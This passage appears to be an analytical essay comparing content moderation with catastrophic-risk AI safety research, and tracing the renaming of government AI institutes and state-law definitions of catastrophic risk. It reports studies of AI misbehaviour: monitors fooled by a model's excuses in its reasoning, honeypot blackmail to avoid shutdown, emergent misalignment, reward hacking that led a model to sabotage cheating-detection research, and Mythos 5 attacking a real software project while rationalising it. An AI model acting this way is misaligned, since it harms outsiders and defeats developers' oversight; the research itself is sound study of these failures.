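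Red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to break its rules, also serves both moderation and catastrophic-risk research. When a trick works, the developers add it to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test. A trick that works on one rule can work on others, so a tester who gets an ethnic joke out of a chatbot may have found a way to get advice on weapons.

Developers have adapted the moderation filter, which looks for forbidden material in a message, to monitor agents. The monitor judges whether a series of actions is something the agent's users would want, often by reading the agent's written reasoning. This makes it easier to mislead than a filter, because an excuse in the reasoning can make a bad action look acceptable, while no excuse changes whether a message contains a slur. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and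 colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one incident at the company because the model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were fine.

Monitors also depend on models putting their reasoning into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability researchers now concentrate on detecting misalignment from a model's internal activity. Moderators seldom need such tools, because forbidden text can offend people only if it appears in the output.

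Some tests are useful for only one kind of work. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do without restrictions, so testers may first switch off the company's filters. Moderators have no reason to do this when testing for insults, because they already know a chatbot can write them and only need to find out whether it will.

Researchers who look for deception or betrayal often use a "honeypot," a situation that gives the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. For instance, an agent may learn that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. A model that realizes it is being tested may behave better, a concern that affects almost every result of this kind. This concern matters less in moderation, where real users send much the same requests as testers.

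Fairness audits need many cases, because one rejected job application looks the same whether or not the software is biased. An auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results, or examine a deployed system's past decisions. Auditors can find discrimination this way that red-teaming would miss, but they can't learn whether an agent would resist being shut down.

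The table shows how often the papers in Silva and Oduro's sample used various methods and kinds of evidence. A paper could use several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
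| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The two fields' empirical standards overlap more than Roytburg and Miller suggest when they call them "almost entirely disjoint." Most ethics papers use automated scores too, and only about one in ten studies people. But safety researchers do most of the work on attacks and models' internal workings, and ethics researchers do most of the audits. Roytburg and Miller think each field could use the other's tools. Interpretability might help an auditor find out why a system discriminates, and methods for consulting the public might help safety researchers decide which human values a model should follow.

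The two sides also write about different things. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severely, but their numbers don't establish this. As they acknowledge, their definitions assigned most research on social bias to ethics. Nearly nine in ten safety abstracts also mention no harm to any person or social group, so few would mention Black people whatever the field's members believe.

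Their sample does contain a more practical reason for the two sides to talk. Several papers found that toxicity filters, and training meant to make models less toxic or better aligned, harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. OpenAI's image filtering caused a similar fairness problem in DALL·E 2. The papers in the sample all framed the harm as an ethics problem, so a developer who read only safety research could easily miss it.

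Moderation and catastrophic-risk research therefore share many methods for changing what a model does, but few for finding out what is wrong with it. A company can reasonably have one team train a model not to produce slurs, give weapons advice or commit sabotage. But if that team uses only one kind of test, it will probably miss something important.

### Emergent misalignment

Success on one problem may not carry over to another, even if the same training method is used for both. The best-known evidence that good or bad behavior can spread comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through safety training, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to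 programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers, the retrained model praised enslaving humans or gave a bored user dangerous advice. On a wider set of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, its rate of misaligned answers was about 6%.

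They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that each user said they needed the code to teach a computer security class. That model behaved normally. The effect apparently depended on something like the ill will that the first examples implied, and not only on the bad code.

In a comparison more relevant to moderation, Betley and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. It accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code model did but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, even though it talked about enslaving humanity. Someone who tested only refusals would have wrongly judged the compliant model more worrying.

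Later work showed that training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of internal activity in affected models, which they called a "toxic persona." Strengthening this pattern made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behavior.

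The toxic persona is probably the best evidence that bad speech and more serious misalignment can have a common cause. But these experiments mostly measured what models said in answer to questions, such as that humans should be slaves, rather than what they did. Domingues and colleagues and *An Emergent Mirage* showed that the effect is also less uniform and more fragile than its name suggests.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested what a model does as well as what it says in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They let a model learn to cheat on programming exercises, for example by making a test report success without solving the problem. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. In 12% of trials, for example, it tried to sabotage research on detecting such cheating. After ordinary safety training, based on human ratings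 of chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training worked better when the examples were more varied.

A fault in how a model acts can spread to what it says, and safety training can then fix only its behavior in chat. A company that used conversations to check its safety training would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

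### Teaching a model to give advice

Kutasov and colleagues started from a similar failure. In 2025 Anthropic found that its own and its competitors' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for agents.

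To look for a way to reduce such misbehavior, researchers retrained a Claude 4 model in various ways and tested it in three kinds of honeypot scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the new training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Added training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
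| Similar examples, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model has no tools and does not face the choice itself. Yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of direct examples, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behavior, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass the three honeypots.

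Training a model on conversations that contain good advice can therefore improve its conduct, but Kutasov and colleagues' other results show that the improvement depends on what else the conversations contain. To make the training examples, they had Claude write an answer to each user and then rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The model seems to have benefited from careful explanations of why an action was right or wrong, which a standard refusal doesn't contain.

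They also ran an experiment much closer to ordinary moderation, in which they trained the model to decline harmful requests. In one version, they added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied background instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. With these additions, the model's scores on the honeypots improved faster. They call the difference "small but significant" in the results section, although they say in the introduction that the training "substantially" reduced misconduct. Refusal training can evidently improve an agent's conduct somewhat, and it helps more if the examples look less like plain chat.

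Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model may fall back on what it has read about AIs, much of it science fiction, when its training doesn't cover a situation. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

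Kutasov and colleagues note that they ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that the honeypots cover only a few kinds of wrongdoing. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also report that Anthropic had used the techniques on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5, and that those models were much better aligned.

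### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) happened two months later. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to solve a cybersecurity exercise but instead tried to get malicious code into an unrelated, real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

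The institute's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Models that work on long tasks periodically summarize their progress and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

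With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Whenever it continued the task, it attacked, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

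Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not test this, which would have required details of the training. A simpler explanation for some of the runs is that a question about harm prompts a model to reason about harm, which it may never do in the middle of a task. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacks involved any written reasoning about harm to real people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also produced bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored that conclusion, which allowed the model to continue.

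Either explanation would make it harder to judge an agent by talking to it. Earlier experiments had shown models refusing a harmful request in words while carrying it out with their tools. Here nobody asked for anything harmful, and the models often answered direct questions correctly.

The institute then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or less for the other six models, and Anthropic's newer models almost never did it. Those newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether this suspicion or better training explains the low rate. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that its tools were returning fabricated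 results.

These findings don't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*. If Anthropic used the same techniques on Mythos 5, as its stated practice implies, they were not enough for this task. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods wouldn't cancel out training that rewards the wrong thing. The institute's researchers suspect, on indirect evidence, that training which favored finishing tasks was part of the cause. A model could learn good values from conversations about ethics while thousands of programming exercises also taught it to finish the job.

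In a December 2026 statement of research priorities, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment, not a new experimental result, but it comes from the company that published the most encouraging results, and it fits the institute's findings and MacDiarmid's.

The experiments therefore support a limited connection between what a model says and what it does. Training on text can improve or damage an agent's behavior, so research on chatbots' answers has some relevance to catastrophic risk. But the improvement is too unreliable for a company to assume that a model that gives polite answers will behave well as an agent, and it seems to depend more on teaching the model reasons than on teaching it to refuse. No experiment described here tested whether training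 a model specifically against slurs or stereotypes makes it less likely to deceive its developers or resist shutdown.

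## Attempts to separate the meanings with new names and legal definitions

Moderation and catastrophic-risk research need different tests even when they use the same training methods, so people have practical as well as political reasons to want separate names for them. The table lists five names proposed to replace "AI safety."

| Name | Who promoted it | What it was meant to leave out | What became of it |
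|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yudkowsky, Christiano and others, from the mid-2010s | Ordinary accidents, such as car crashes | AI companies also use it for making chatbots polite or knowledgeable |
| Existential safety | David Krueger and Andrew Critch, in 2020 | Every harm short of an existential catastrophe | Specialists use it but often shorten it to "AI safety" |
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Yudkowsky, by 2023 | Bias, offensive text and other lesser harms | Known within the community, little used outside it |
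| Responsible AI | Technology companies, then Andrew Ng in 2025 | The idea that the technology itself is dangerous | Still common, and still covers misinformation and other social harms |
| AI security | The British government, in 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech | The name of an institute that also studies fraud and child abuse images |

### Names from the existential-risk community

Yudkowsky was using "AI alignment" by 2016, when he gave a talk about what to do if a robot's goals do not match people's. "Alignment" seemed narrower than "safety," which at the time often meant keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become the more popular and more specific term for technical work on existential risk.

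Researchers never quite agreed on what "alignment" meant. Christiano used it for getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Yudkowsky once defined it more broadly, and Christiano objected that this definition would cover even making an AI better at politics so that the AI didn't start a war by accident. After a long argument with another researcher about the history of the word, Christiano began calling his version "intent alignment."

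Neither version excluded content moderation. If alignment means making a system pursue the aims its makers intend, and a company intends its chatbot to be inoffensive, then training it not to tell ethnic jokes is alignment. The companies were also using a training method that Christiano had helped develop as alignment research, so they had some justification for using the word. One participant in an online discussion of these names complained that industry researchers used "alignment" even more broadly, for making a model more knowledgeable, which need not involve danger. By June 2023, Andreessen thought the term belonged to people who wanted to restrict speech.

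Krueger and Critch, then a researcher at Berkeley, put "existential safety" in the title of a research agenda in 2020. The term's meaning is harder to broaden than that of "alignment" because it names the outcome to avoid. When Krueger joined the British institute as a founding research director, fellow research director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher, a distinction that "AI safety" alone no longer conveyed.

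But people tend to drop the word "existential," which makes the term ambiguous again. Krueger himself doubts that anyone can say exactly which technical research counts as existential safety, since researchers still disagree about what would reduce the risk. He prefers to use the term for the problem and for the people who work on it.

Yudkowsky intended the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" to be impossible to soften. He thought "AI safety" had come to mean fundable, relatable subjects associated with the academic left, though another forum member objected that people usually called those subjects AI ethics. The new name was too blunt for a company to use for a profanity filter, or for a government ministry to adopt. One critic of the movement wrote that because the name hadn't caught on, the movement had no name its members endorsed. The critic called them "doomers," knowing they found it rude,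 and offered to switch if they agreed on something else. But he expected that if a milder name such as "AI pessimist" caught on, it would attract the same newcomers who had driven Yudkowsky away from "AI safety."

Choosing a name is difficult because if a word is respectable enough for officials and companies to adopt, they can also apply it to other work.

### Ng's "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a longtime skeptic of existential risk, wanted a name that excluded it. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), written in the week of the Paris summit, argued that AI is like a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. Ng wanted to stop harmful uses such as pornographic deepfakes, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products, but he dismissed the fears discussed at Bletchley as science fiction.

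"Responsible AI" covers much of what moderators do but excludes loss of control, the opposite of Yudkowsky's word. Companies had used the phrase for such work long before Ng recommended it. Google, for example, had a Responsible Innovation Team.

Ng accepted that some machines are unsafe even when used carefully, such as an airplane that is likely to have an accident however skilled the pilot. His argument therefore depends on whether AI is more like the laptop or the airplane. The laptop was a fair comparison for a chatbot that only answered questions, but it is a poor one for Mythos 5. Ng could reply that its testers had switched off the usual safeguards, but they had not chosen for it to attack a real software project.

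### Britain's AI Security Institute

In the same week as Ng's letter, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." A new "criminal misuse" team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, partly on ways to stop people from making child abuse images with AI. The institute would also work with the defense ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

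The government's press release called the announcement a "reset," but Kyle said the institute's work "won't change," and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) said in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on." He wrote that the staff's work did not center on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such an organization, but he cited no poll or other evidence for this.

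The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding plan, which included tests of "societal impacts", or with the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), in which Sunak said the institute would study bias and misinformation. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*, pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce society's biases when transport and emergency services use it.

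Kyle's description fits the institute's testing better than it fits its remit. In May 2024 the institute published results for five language models. The tests covered the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act as agents, and how easily people could get around their safeguards, but not bias. Still, the government's announcement that the institute would not focus on bias suggests that some people had expected it to.

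Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration. In Paris that week, Vance had dismissed talk of AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, though it gave its own reasons, global governance and national security. Kyle did not say he was trying to please Washington. But the assurance about freedom of speech looks like an answer to American critics, because the institute tested models and had no power to decide what anyone could say.

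Meyer also wrote that the institute had stopped watching societal risks. It was still focused on AI running amok, though he wrote that it no longer seemed to be. Kyle's statement to Parliament cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks. The institute later investigated why agents attacked outsiders nobody had told them to attack.

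The AI Security Institute also kept some of its work on society. In October 2026 its homepage featured a study it had published in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, which would have fitted under "societal impacts" in 2023. The homepage also featured a comparison of AI models' hacking skills, in which recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. None of the featured work was about bias. Kyle had said his department would handle that elsewhere, through a program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which means checking that organizations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

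So the new name seems to have changed little, except that the institute no longer has bias on its agenda. It did not give the institute more power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, but that it depends on companies' goodwill because it cannot legally make them hand over a model, and that its access has been under threat. The institute also now makes announcements alongside the security services. In October 2026, it and the National Cyber Security Centre were among the bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

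### The American center's two new names

*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) announced on June 3, 2025, that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that the center would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards." Carvão (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory.

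Lutnick gave no example of censorship, and the old institute had worked largely through voluntary arrangements. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to collaborate with it on testing. Lutnick may have been thinking of the parts of the institute's founding mandate that dealt with discrimination and with identifying AI-generated content. In March 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, said that one focus was watermarking, which marks such content so that people can recognize it.

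The center kept the tests for weapons and hacking. It was instructed to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," to write voluntary guidelines on security, and to assess both American and adversary AI systems. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same." Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also saw the old mission continuing, and its spokesman MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed this to bipartisan support.

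The new list of tasks did not mention discrimination, privacy or watermarking. It also left out loss of control, unless that comes under "covert, malicious behavior," a phrase Lutnick's department used only about adversaries' systems. Kyle, by contrast, had explicitly kept loss of control when he dropped bias. The administration's AI Action Plan did support research on controlling AI systems a month after the list appeared.

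The center still examined some speech. Its tasks included looking for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI, and the Action Plan soon called for testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, which requires judging the political slant of a chatbot's answers.

*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argued that the important change was in the center's purpose. It was now industry's main point of contact in the government and was supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. OpenAI had suggested in March that the institute become a single "front door" for companies dealing with the government. Carvão and his co-authors saw this as putting speed before scrutiny.

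They also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the coming Action Plan. About 41% of submissions from large technology companies favored faster development with fewer restrictions, while nearly 94% of civil society groups and individuals in that category focused on safety, responsible AI and the public interest. The commenters are not a representative sample, but the figures suggest that the center's new purpose was closer to what some companies wanted than to what most of these other respondents did.

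NIST's center has since changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The opening description of its work is nearly the same, except that "SI systems" has replaced "AI systems." The administration that removed "safety" from the name has now added Bostrom's word, "superintelligence." The name still doesn't indicate which dangers the center looks for.

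Outsiders have trouble finding out about the US government's AI safety work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to another version of the report, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) appeared in September. The Associated Press headline still used the name "center for AI safety", although the division had been renamed twice.

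### Does "security" fit?

"Security" usually suggests protection from someone hostile, and Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use this to distinguish AI safety from AI security in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If she fears only a bad connection, she can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows that something went wrong on the way. This works well against accidents but not against an opponent like Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key Eve doesn't have.

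By these definitions, the danger that most worries Yudkowsky and Bostrom is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned goals and existential threats as safety problems because nobody attacks the system. They classify bias the same way, giving the example of a medical AI that is secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased. Their distinction can help an engineer choose a defense, but it doesn't separate catastrophe from social harm. Loss of control and unfair decisions both count as safety problems, while tricking a chatbot into giving weapons advice counts as a security problem.

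The British government used "AI security" in much the same sense in 2023. By 2025 Kyle was using it mainly to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm, such as a terrorist who gets help from an unrestricted model, rather than protecting the models themselves from attack. "Security" was therefore already ambiguous when the government chose it to make the institute's focus clearer.

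There is still a case for calling loss of control a security problem. A model that deceives its developers is more like an adversary than an accidental fault. If it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, an ordinary test may miss the problem, just as a checksum designed to catch accidental errors can miss deliberate tampering. Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt. This reasoning works less well for an agent that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction. That agent isn't trying to get past anyone's defenses, and a team that thought only about adversaries might not look for the fault.

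Carvão and colleagues object more broadly that a security approach, though well documented and measurable, is "potentially narrow," whereas safety implies a commitment to consider long-term risks and prevent catastrophic ones. A narrow term could help separate the meanings, but the British version of security isn't limited to catastrophic risks. It includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are among the oldest concerns of trust and safety teams and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Under its new name, the institute keeps out arguments about bias and opinion but does more of this work.

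Other critics worried about whose interests the word "security" would serve. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported their fear that the government was moving from safety to national security. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition to the UK AI Security Institute* (2025) interpreted the partnership with the defense laboratory as a turn toward using frontier AI in defense. It warned that such models could endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattacks. Kyle had described the partnership as a way to assess AI's risks, not to deploy it, so AI Now was judging where the policy might lead. But a ministry that uses AI for defense has its own interest in what counts as a security risk, which the word "security" does not prevent.

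The word's main advantage is political. Officials in a Labour government and a Republican administration accepted it within four months of each other, and both governments kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. They might have continued that testing under the old name too, but Lutnick's remark about censorship suggests that "safety" would have met more resistance in Washington.

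### Definitions in three state laws

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois kept the word "safety" and defined the danger instead. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of the following:

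- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois adopted this definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which revised the state's RAISE Act, contains New York's version. The Illinois General Assembly's bill for the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, contains the Illinois version. The laws' requirements differ more than their definitions.

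| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
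| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, not 50, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original bill used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported. The state then adopted California's term and number, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

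In the online discussion of names, one participant had predicted that even "catastrophic risk" could be weakened until it applied to dozens of deaths rather than millions. The three laws use the term this way. Their 50-death threshold is far below extinction, and because $1 billion in damage also qualifies, a cyberattack could count without hurting anyone. There are good reasons for a low threshold, though. A company can plan for an event of this size, and a court can decide whether one happened. A model that could help kill 51 people with a biological weapon might also help kill far more.

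None of the definitions explicitly excludes speech or bias, but in practice they exclude nearly all of both. A model's ethnic joke would not kill 50 people, and telling it is not among the kinds of conduct the definitions require. A hiring program might wrong thousands of applicants, but it would do so through thousands of separate decisions, none involving a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control. Law firms have drawn a similar distinction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with concerns such as misinformation and privacy, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state laws and proposals on bias, discrimination and consumer deception.

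The definitions also cover help with a pathogen, which counts as a catastrophic risk if it is at expert level, but not if the model only gives information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. This excludes the recipe for household poison and anything a terrorist could copy from a textbook. The laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They also forbid materially false statements about that risk, but not exaggerated claims about how polite a chatbot is. They do not require chatbots to refuse particular questions.

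The legal definition, unlike the ordinary sense of "security," doesn't require an attacker, so it covers a model that evades its developer's control even if nobody wanted it to. The laws also set a lower threshold for a "critical safety incident," which a developer must report. An incident qualifies if loss of control injures one person, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Mythos 5's attack during the British tests apparently would have met neither condition, because nobody was hurt and the model was trying to fool an outside programmer rather than Anthropic.

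The single-incident rule excludes some of what existential-risk researchers fear. If people gradually handed so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, there might be no single incident. More than 50 separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot wouldn't count either. The laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activities, which would include lawful military uses of AI.

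A legal definition is harder to stretch than a name because legislators must vote openly to change it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not the definition of "catastrophic risk." In New York, the office that enforces the law may recommend changes to any part of it. Either legislature could still add discrimination or misinformation to its definition. These definitions don't control how people use "safety" outside the law. New York's statute deals mainly with the kind of danger Ng called science fiction. Its full name, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, combines "responsible AI," the term he preferred, with "AI safety," the term he wanted to replace.

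## What the confusion cost

Ministers and legislators sought new names and definitions partly because the name "AI safety" seemed to be doing damage. People have blamed it for making engineers scornful of extinction risk and for turning Republican officials against their own government's testing institute. Bias researchers also have a grievance, because the British institute dropped their subject when it changed its name. But the shared label caused these losses only if they would not have happened under separate names, and few of those complaining have tried to show that.

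### Engineers and researchers

Yitz predicted in 2022 that censorship in the name of safety would put programmers off the whole subject, and people in the field have since told stories consistent with that prediction. In one, which the teller had heard through the grapevine, some well-funded AI companies trailing the leaders raised an alarm whenever someone might have tricked a minor model into breaking its rules. Their employees reportedly grew mildly disillusioned and came to see safety as unserious.

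The name would matter in a company like that. Chasing false alarms is annoying under any name, but it would hardly lower an engineer's opinion of research on extinction unless both were called the same thing. The person who told the story heard it secondhand, though, and didn't name the company.

Surveys of researchers don't show the effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a survey from October 2023, when ChatGPT had been refusing requests for almost a year. Of the researchers asked, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, slightly more than in the previous survey, which was conducted fourteen months earlier, before ChatGPT's release. More than half called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in AI.

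If chatbot refusals had badly damaged AI safety's reputation among AI researchers, the 70% figure should have been lower than in 2022, though it might have risen further without the refusals. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part in the survey, which took place four months before Google's pictures of Black founding fathers appeared.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though many did not know the field's specific concepts. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough. The experts fell into two groups: one saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Ng and Bostrom disagree about much the same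 thing, and would even if no chatbot had ever refused a request. Neither survey reports asking researchers whether refusals had changed their minds.

The bad reputation can also spread in the other direction, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh feared. Fearnley and Habli describe researchers who work on safe and responsible AI but do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism.

### The March 2025 instructions

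In March 2025, NIST, the parent agency of the American AI Safety Institute, issued a new version of the agreement it signs with outside organizations that do research with the institute. The new version dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of its partners. The old agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs, while the new one told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) credits Wired with the first report of the change. The Associated Press later obtained a copy of the document and described the same deletions in *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025).

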